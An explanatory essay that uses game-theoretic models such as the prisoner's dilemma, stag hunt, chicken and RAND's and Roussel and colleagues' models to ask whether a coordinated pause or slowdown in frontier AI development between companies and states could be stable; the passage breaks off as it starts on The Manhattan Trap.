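# The prisoner's dilemma, the dollar auction and the AI race: can a pause or coordinated slowdown be stable?

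## What are these games, and when is a pause stable?

In September 2026, the heads of several rival AI companies said within days of one another that the most advanced AI systems were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued this in an essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Many observers doubted that much would follow. David Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* compared the situation to an arms race in which no one will slow down first. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies saw themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma".

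That term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A second game, the dollar auction, is often discussed alongside it. This is an open auction in which the highest bidder wins the prize, but the two highest bidders both pay their bids. People who apply the dollar auction to AI argue that the leading developers have spent so much that each would rather spend more than quit with nothing. If either argument is right, a joint slowdown will fail even when every party to it is sincere.

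### Who would stop, and what they would stop doing

The players are companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, which compete for customers and investors, and states, above all the United States and China. Commentators often conflate the two. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) warned that "any lab or country" slowing alone risks defeat. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was speaking of states when he said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

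Competition between companies differs from competition between states because only companies have a government above them. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* pointed out that safety stops being a competitive handicap if one set of rules binds every frontier developer. The United States could in principle impose such rules on its own companies, but nobody can impose them on the United States and China, who would have to bind themselves.

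The players could also agree to different kinds of restraint. A pause means that they stop advancing frontier capabilities (those of the most capable systems) for a time, with the option to resume. Pacing means that they advance no faster than safety work allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explicitly called for pacing, not an end to model training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Martin attributes this preference to a certain fatalism in the industry. On this view, if someone is bound to invent the technology eventually, an indefinite pause is not practical, but a slight slowdown might be.

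Some proposals ask for less than either. In June 2026, Anthropic argued only for making a slowdown or temporary pause possible if the world comes to want one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that also asked for the ability to slow AI development but not for anyone to slow it yet, as the news site The Decoder noted.

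Pacing requires less of each party, so it is probably easier to accept, but it is harder to police. Two honest companies can disagree about how much safety work is adequate, and each may then think the other is cheating. The games below have only two moves, Pause and Race, and "Pause" can stand for either kind of restraint.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, first tested the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The game takes its name from a story by Albert Tucker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells a version of it. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each will get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

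In the AI version of the game, two developers, A and B, take the place of the suspects. Each must choose between pausing and racing without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, based on everything that player cares about, including profit, national security or survival. For now, only the order of the payoffs matters, not the distances between them. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

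| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

In the standard notation, R (the reward) is what each player gets if both pause, and P (the punishment) is what each gets if both race. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races gets T (the temptation) and the one that pauses gets S (the sucker's payoff).

Suppose T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both pausing is not an equilibrium, because either player could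 raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

The argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia article observes. A player need not distrust its rival or even think about it, so a developer that was certain of its rival's restraint would still have a reason to race. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Game Theory* gives this as the reason AI races might persist even if every participant agreed that they risked catastrophe.

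### What each ordering implies for a pause

All of this depended on the numbers in the table, and other numbers can make it a different game. Two comparisons determine which game it is. The first is whether a player prefers to pause (R) or race (T) if the other side pauses. The second is whether the player prefers to pause (S) or race (P) if the other side races.

| Game | Ordering | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to racing | Equilibria, without randomising |
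|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S, with R > P | Pause | Race | Both pause, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Pause | One races, the other pauses |
| Pausing is dominant | R > T and S > P | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is not credible by itself. For a pause to hold, either the payoffs must change or the players must meet repeatedly so that cheating now leaves them worse off later.

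The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In this game, a pause can hold without any penalty for breaking it, because a player that expects the other to pause does best by pausing. But a player that expects the other to race does best by racing, so both racing is also an equilibrium, and two players who fear each other can stay there even though each would prefer that both pause.

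In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The AI equivalent is a race so dangerous that a developer would rather give way than race a rival that won't stop, but would keep going if its rival gave way. A joint pause is not an equilibrium of this game, but a pause by only one side is, so each side has reason to convince the other that it will never stop.

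If pausing is a dominant strategy, each player would stop even if its rival carried on, so no treaty is needed. The signatories of the July petition evidently do not think their employers are in this position, since they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single lab from slowing down.

Discussions of the AI race tend to skip the possibility that the game is Deadlock, in which racing is dominant and the players also prefer racing together to pausing together. There is then no dilemma, because the prisoner's dilemma requires R > P. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race game with Deadlock payoffs in each round (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6), so two players who both develop unsafely do better per round than two who both develop safely. The dilemma appears only when the game counts the risk of disaster that unsafe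 play builds up. Over a whole race, two consistently safe players expect 59 points each, while two consistently unsafe ones expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum level of that risk. Joint safety therefore has the higher expected score once p exceeds about 13%.

These games are closely related. Bruns (2018) describes how swapping the rank of two outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and how a further swap can turn that into a game without conflict. A penalty that pushed T below R would make the first swap. A guarantee that a developer that paused alone would not be ruined would make the second, if it were generous enough to lift S above P. To make a pause possible, then, a policy has to change one ranking for each player that matters, but it need not make anyone less selfish.

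AI competition also doesn't have to be a single game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It classifies these by analogy and doesn't measure what any company or government wants, but the classification illustrates how two rivals could be in a stag hunt over testing standards and a prisoner's dilemma over the next large training run.

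### Three things "stable" can mean

People who call a pause unstable may have any of three failures in mind. Game theory deals most directly with the failure in which some party gains by leaving. In the payoff table alone, a joint pause avoids this failure in the stag hunt and where pausing is dominant, but not in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. The table is harsher than reality in one respect, because it gives each player a single move and no chance to respond. A company that resumed training might see its rivals resume within weeks, and would then receive the payoff T only briefly. A pause is therefore stable in this sense if no party gains by leaving, given how the others would respond. Whether a party gains depends a good deal on how quickly the others would notice.

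A pause may also have to survive mistrust and error. The stag hunt shows why this is a separate requirement. Let q be the probability that a player assigns to the other's pausing. Pausing then has an expected payoff of qR + (1 − q)S and racing one of qT + (1 − q)P, so that pausing is better only if

q > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The sizes of the payoffs do matter in the stag hunt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the probability that the other hunter will join is more than 3/4. A hunter who is 70% confident that the other will join should therefore go after the hare, even though the joint hunt is an equilibrium and both prefer it.

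More players make a pause less stable. Suppose five companies face those same payoffs and a single defector is enough to spoil the pause. Each company then needs to be 75% sure that all four others will hold, which means about 93% sure of each one if their decisions are independent. Mistakes can also end a pause. If one company misreads a rival's permitted training run as a breach, its best reply is to race, which gives the rival a real reason to race too, even though neither wanted to cheat.

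Finally, a pause has to last long enough to be useful, and the table doesn't measure time. Amodei estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). A pause with a 5% chance of collapsing in any given month has a 54% chance of lasting one year and a 29% chance of lasting two. Even a pause that holds could achieve little if it comes too early. Amodei thinks this would have happened in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

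### Why "everyone would prefer it" is not enough

The claim that everyone would prefer a joint pause to a joint race means only that R > P. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, so it doesn't establish which of the three games the players are in. No player can move between a joint race and a joint pause alone. A player who leaves a joint pause alone gets T, and a player who leaves a joint race alone gets S.

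The usual second half of the claim, that nobody wants to be the only one to stop, adds P > S. That rules out chicken but not the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. Bessent's remark about China supports no more than this. To tell the two remaining games apart, we have to compare T and R by asking whether a company that knew its rivals had stopped would still want to carry on. Martin says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other would not take advantage. Players in a stag hunt need such assurance, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would do no good, since the player that received it would race anyway.

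Even R > P is open to dispute. Amodei gave three reasons against a pause in his second essay: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first is a fear of S, which a pause that included those states would address. The other two could count against a pause that everyone joined. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all relevant parties took part. Someone who would oppose even that pause is not being forced to race.

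A shared preference is no better as evidence of the other two kinds of stability. A company can't infer from it how likely its rivals are to keep their word, and in a stag hunt the company's best choice depends on that likelihood. Preferences can also change. A developer that welcomes a pause in September, when it is level with its competitors and shaken by a recent accident, may rank the outcomes differently in March if it has fallen behind or found a cheaper way to train its next model.

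## Why is the AI race called a prisoner's dilemma?

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma have to show that T > R, so that a developer or state would race even if its rival had stopped. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every field. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote him in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to illustrate the view that racing is each state's dominant strategy.

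More recently, ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), a press release from another think tank, makes the same case, arguing that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. Even some campaigners for a ban accept part of this argument. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence but describes a domestic ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament", because Chinese companies such as Alibaba would carry on.

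### The premises

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises.

1. Whoever finishes first gains a large and lasting advantage. Against a rival that has paused, racing therefore wins a prize that a joint pause would leave unclaimed. This supports T > R.
2. Finishing second is very bad. Against a rival that is racing, pausing makes defeat close to certain, while racing at least gives a chance of winning. This supports P > S.
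3. One side's restraint does not stop the other. This supports neither inequality directly. It means that a player can't hope to bring about a joint pause by pausing, so it has to take the rival's choice as given and compare T with R, or P with S.
4. Breaches are hard to see. This keeps T above R even after the players have signed an agreement, since a party that cheats in secret can enjoy T for a long time before anyone responds.

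Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, stated the first premise in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The other premises appear in AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), which warned that a unilateral halt could erode democracies' advantages over China and recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them.

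These four premises don't establish that R > P, which a prisoner's dilemma also requires. Some opponents of a pause give reasons to doubt it. AEI's 2023 article argued that a pause would delay advances in medicine and energy whether or not China joins. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most or all intellectual work. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that reaching AGI faster could make the world more stable, because the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before it arrives, when states may misjudge one another. Miles Brundage argues the opposite in the same collection, on the grounds that rapid development makes developers cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only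 for someone who leans towards Brundage's view.

Another objection to the third premise is that a rival's choice may depend on one's own. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had not said whether it would pursue AI powerful enough to dominate other states. AI was one of its many priorities, and an American crash programme could provoke the race it was meant to win. If so, the United States would be choosing between a joint pause and a joint race, and should prefer the pause because R > P. This objection applies even if racing is the dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy is the best choice only when one's own choice doesn't change the rival's.

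### Racing to the Precipice

The premises specify which payoffs are larger but not how a race produces them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first well-known model of how competition leads AI developers to neglect safety. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

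A large μ means that skill matters a lot, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the one that skimps most on safety wins.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

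Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, at a cost of ε/n. The two effects balance when

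s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both lower s.

The paper also solves the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
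| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Unexpectedly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to weigh the risk of causing a disaster in a race it would have won anyway, while a team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety. When every team knows all capabilities, the leader cuts safety only as far as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up, so the danger is greatest when the top two are close. Whether this is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability depends on the other parameters. With little enmity and a small μ, it can be safer for the teams to know all capabilities.

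Extra teams usually increase the danger. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, more teams can reduce it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

This depends largely on how much the teams mind losing. At e = 1, a team gets 0 if a rival succeeds safely and 0 if the world suffers a disaster. A team that is about to lose would therefore be no worse off in a disaster, and will accept almost any risk of one for a chance to win. At e = 0, a team gains nothing by overtaking a rival, so every team chooses complete safety.

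Enmity, e, is the gap between winning and losing as a share of the gap between winning and disaster, so it depends on how bad disaster is as well as on how much a team hates its rivals. A team that feared disaster far more than defeat would have an e close to 0 even if it badly wanted to win. The alarming rows of the table therefore describe teams for which losing to a careful rival is at least half as bad as a catastrophe.

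The model is also not exactly a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 1. In equilibrium, both choose s = 0.5 and each expects a payoff of 0.25, whereas each would expect 0.5 if both chose complete safety. This resembles the dilemma, except that no single level of safety is best whatever the rival does. The difference is easier to see if each team has only two choices, complete safety or one lower level.

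| Lower level of safety | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Stag hunt |

A team facing a careful rival gains from a small cut in safety but not from a large one, because the extra risk of disaster then outweighs the better chance of winning. Safety collapses only because each team can cut a little, see its rival do the same, and cut a little more. At least in this model, then, an agreement that sets a clear safety standard could hold, while one that lets each developer judge its own precautions would gradually weaken.

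### RAND's two countries

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI. It models two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Roussel and colleagues credit the model with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, which until then had been rival accounts of the race.

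In the model, exactly one of the two countries develops AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because the loser can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to develop AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, where x is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

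In the notation of the payoff table, with the baseline pace in the place of Pause, this gives:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Let g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) be the expected gain from accelerating, before subtracting the cost c. Then T − R = g − c, P − S = g and R − P = c. Since g and c are positive, P > S and R > P. If g is larger than c, then T > R as well, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game.

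For example, let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2, so that g = 18. If c = 10, accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's payoff from 70 to 78, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 30, accelerating lowers the payoff from 70 to 58, and both countries staying at baseline is an equilibrium. But the condition on q, the probability that the other country will hold back, simplifies to q > g/c, so when c = 30 each country must still be more than 60% sure that the other will hold back.

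RAND's prisoner's dilemma is therefore fairly mild. Racing harms the countries by c, and the game is a dilemma only if c is smaller than g, which cannot exceed half the gap between winning and losing. Someone who believes that a race would probably end in catastrophe, and also that no country can risk leaving it, is not describing this game. *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues' summary of their own paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes a similar point when it says that critics of a moratorium assume losing control of AI would do less harm than supremacy would do good.

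RAND's simplifications also rule out some games, such as chicken, where the better reply to racing is to hold back. The model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining a rival that is already racing, and P > S always holds. RAND lists this assumption among those it would like to relax. If a second racer added enough risk, holding back would become the better reply. Even if neither country accelerates, somebody still builds AGI at the baseline pace and collects A, so the model applies more directly to pacing than to a moratorium.

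A second version of the model adds time. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries instead receive interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let C be a country's return per round when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it alone accelerates. If the countries choose a pace and stick to it, a joint baseline is an equilibrium when

(g − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F.

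Beliefs about timelines now matter as well as beliefs about costs. When AGI seems close, p is small and the final prize matters most, while the interim returns matter more when AGI seems distant. If g = 18, c = 10 and the baseline pays 1 more per round than accelerating alone, a joint baseline becomes an equilibrium only if p is above 8/9, which means the countries expect to wait more than nine rounds for AGI.

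However, distant timelines help only if C > F, which isn't obvious. A country whose companies sell the newest models could well earn more in the meantime by accelerating alone, which would give it another reason to race. In another version of the model, the countries respond to each other's past choices, and the threat of a permanent race can support restraint.

The model assumes that both governments have the same information and beliefs, so it can't describe a case in which the United States thinks c is large and China thinks it is small. RAND concludes that the two countries would need ways to verify each other's conduct and to establish common knowledge of the risks. This recommendation is mostly about information on what the rivals have chosen to do, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals' capabilities is dangerous. An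 inspection would follow the recommendation and avoid that danger if it revealed a rival's compliance but not how close the rival was to AGI.

### How decisive would winning be?

The gap between winning and losing, A − B, has a large influence in RAND's model, and advocates of racing usually assume it is enormous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines this premise. Many advocates expect the winner to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

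Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the race as its advocates see it, with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They then argue that a joint race is more dangerous than the advocates assume. Besides AI escaping human control, they list misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical safety research can at best remove the first of these risks, so they lower P, the payoff when both sides race, from 2 to 1. P is still higher than S, the payoff for holding back while the other side races, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the added danger only makes it worse. Their doubts about the prize do more to weaken the case for racing.

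They point out that no single step in AI progress need be decisive. A country with very advanced AI might overwhelm one that has today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. The leader would then need a very large lead, and they give several reasons why it might not get one:

- Each further improvement from more computing power and data may cost more than the last, so the leader has to work harder than its pursuers. A pursuer can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's.
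- Spies could steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally thought to reach the second or third of five security levels, where only the fifth is enough to resist the best-resourced states.
- A state that believed it was about to lose for good could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

Even a big lead in technology might not give a country control over others. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to achieve its aims there, and that its lead over China is much smaller than its lead over those opponents was. Military strength may also depend on how many drones and other weapons a country can build. If so, better software would help only as fast as factories could use it.

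The best reply is that AI may soon speed up AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each improve their systems by 10% a month and one is six months ahead. The leader's systems are then about 1.8 times as capable as the follower's. If, past a certain level, AI does enough of the research to raise the rate to 30% a month, the leader's systems will be about 4.8 times as capable by the time the follower reaches that level, although the leader is still six months ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that such a feedback loop could create substantial leads, particularly if improvements in algorithms don't run into the same diminishing returns as computing power and data. Mateusz is more sceptical, since nobody knows what would start the loop or where it would stop.

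Neither side can settle this at present, because it depends on how fast the loop would run and whether a leader could turn a few months of superiority into lasting control before its rivals caught up, stole the model or attacked. Past wars are weak evidence because in none of them did the gap widen so quickly, but the stronger side also never faced an opponent with nuclear weapons, as the United States would in China.

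But the argument for racing doesn't depend on the prize being world domination. In RAND's model, T > R whenever the expected gain from accelerating exceeds the cost, and a large commercial or military lead might be enough. A smaller prize reduces the temptation to race but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the example where A = 100, B = 40 and c = 10, halving the gap between winning and losing reduces g from 18 to 9, just below c. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, but each country would still have to be more than 90% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

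## Does the risk of disaster make it a different game?

Abraham and colleagues' model does not include any extra danger from a second side racing. In a model that does, increasing the harm from a disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, chicken, or a game in which each side would pause whatever the other did.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and a safe win by its rival is worth 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.6, the average of the two, since either could still win later. A disaster leaves both with −C, whoever caused it. A developer that races alone always wins, but with a 10% chance of disaster. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 15% because each takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

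The expected payoffs are then:

- R = 0.6
- T = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1C = 0.9 − 0.1C
- P = 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15C = 0.51 − 0.15C
- S = 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1C = 0.18 − 0.1C

If its rival has paused, a developer does better by racing than by pausing only if C is below 3. If its rival is racing, the threshold is 6.6. Both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race whatever C is.

| C | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
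| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.21 | −0.02 | Prisoner's dilemma (C below 3) |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.09 | −0.22 | Stag hunt (C from 3 to 6.6) |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.62 | Pausing is dominant (C above 6.6) |

Only the developers' view of how bad a disaster would be changes from row to row; the technology and the chance of disaster stay the same. Losing to a careful rival leaves a developer 0.8 worse off than winning. When C = 3, a disaster leaves it 4 worse off than winning, which is five times as much. A developer that thinks a disaster is only twice as bad as defeat is therefore well inside the prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks it is ten times as bad would just about pause alone.

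The two thresholds differ because a developer adds more risk by racing when its rival has paused. Racing then raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10%. If the rival is already racing, joining in raises it only from 10% to 15%, so a disaster has to be worse before the extra risk outweighs the chance of winning.

Now suppose that a joint race has a 30% chance of disaster instead of 15%. P becomes 0.42 − 0.3C, so racing is the better reply to a racing rival only if C is below 1.2. T and R haven't changed, so racing is still the better reply to a paused rival whenever C is below 3. Between 1.2 and 3, the game is chicken. At C = 2, for example, a developer facing a paused rival gets 0.70 by racing and 0.60 by pausing. If the rival races, the developer gets −0.18 by racing and −0.02 by pausing.

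In this example, the stag hunt becomes chicken once the risk from two racers is more than twice the risk from one racing alone. A more dangerous joint race therefore doesn't always make a joint pause easier. Each side may instead hope to frighten the other into stopping first.

### How likely does a disaster have to be?

We can also fix the cost of disaster and vary its probability. Suppose that a joint pause simply preserves the present, which we value at 0. A safe win is worth W, a disaster costs D, and a developer that races alone causes a disaster with probability p. It can then expect (1 − p)W − pD from racing, so it prefers the joint pause if

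p > W / (W + D).

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the probability of disaster, p, has to exceed 50% for fear of it to restrain a state. If disaster would be nine times as bad, p has to exceed only 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, only 1%. Anyone who says fear of disaster could restrain states only if disaster were more likely than not is assuming that extinction would be no worse than winning would be good.

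The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival, because a state deciding whether to leave a joint pause has a rival that has stopped. Fear of losing, the usual reason for racing, matters when the state is unsure that its rival will stop. Suppose p = 20%, a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win a joint race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will pause. If losing is three times as bad as that, the state needs to be more than 62% sure. Greater fear of losing makes a pause more fragile, but it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

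Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gave an early version of this argument. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player that builds alone takes 10 from the other, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. She then changes the game so that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10. A player that builds alone now expects −1, and the other expects −10. If both build, each expects −6, and if neither builds, both get 0. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

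If Grace's other numbers stay the same, the chance of disaster has to be between 45% and 90% for the game to be a stag hunt. Above 90%, neither player would build even if the other did. She compares this to the way everyone avoids eating sand, which takes no treaty, only knowledge of what eating sand is like. The thresholds are so high because she assumes disaster is no worse for a player than defeat. She points out that she made up the parameters and that extinction would be far worse than she assumed. More recently, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she described going fast as "not clearly good, even selfishly".

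It is hard to say what ratio of D to W the people in charge have in mind. Roussel and colleagues note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures suggest that D is large, but W could be large too. Grace observes that people who expect AI to bring very long lives may fear dying just before it arrives. For them, a pause has a downside even if everyone joins it.

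Grace also has a model in which a developer should slow down even if its rival is racing at full speed. Half of the value of the developer's safety work carries over to the rival, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more to the developer than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. This sharing may not help a joint pause, however. In the worked example with a 15% joint risk, if a paused developer's safety work halves the risk from a lone racer to 5%, giving way to a racer becomes the better choice once C exceeds 3.2 instead of 6.6. But racing alone also becomes safer, and it remains tempting until C reaches 7. Sharing safety work therefore produces a game of chicken when C is between 3.2 and 7.

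### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

Roussel and colleagues developed a fuller model, in a preprint dated May 2026, of two states that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. It has four variables:

- The capability gap measures how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
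- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. It has no upper limit, so a disaster can be much worse than defeat.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable or faster state wins.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that pauses and wins never does. They base the 15% on surveys, including responses from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys are weak support for that figure because the researchers estimated the danger from AI, not how much racing adds to it.

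Pausing in this model is also closer to careful development than to a halt. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, and does so safely. A state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning. The model assumes that enough care would remove the danger altogether.

The two states can find themselves in one of four "worlds", depending on which outcomes are equilibria:

- In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma, along with cases in which racing is dominant for one state and the other races in reply.
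- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- In Safe Harmony, a disaster would be so costly that both states pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Subversion can occur only if one state is more capable than the other. For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following values of C as the borders between the other three worlds.

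| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption if C is below | Trust if C is between | Safe Harmony if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both borders because there is less to gain by cutting safety. More uncertainty lowers them because cutting safety is less likely to decide the race. A state that races against an equal that has paused wins about 82% of the time with σ = 0.1 and about 68% with σ = 0.2.

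Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, though, one of the two states always wins, and a higher σ makes the winner depend more on luck. So the result is better evidence that a pause is easier when speed matters little than that it is easier when superintelligence may be impossible.

Trust covers a wide range of C in the first row because one racer already creates most of the danger. The chance of catastrophe is about 12% if only one of two equal states races, since the racer sometimes loses, and 15% if both race. A state that sees its rival racing therefore adds less than three percentage points of risk by joining, so only a very great fear of disaster would stop it.

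### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who advocate racing. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Without trying to estimate the risk of disaster, they argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is very dangerous in three ways.

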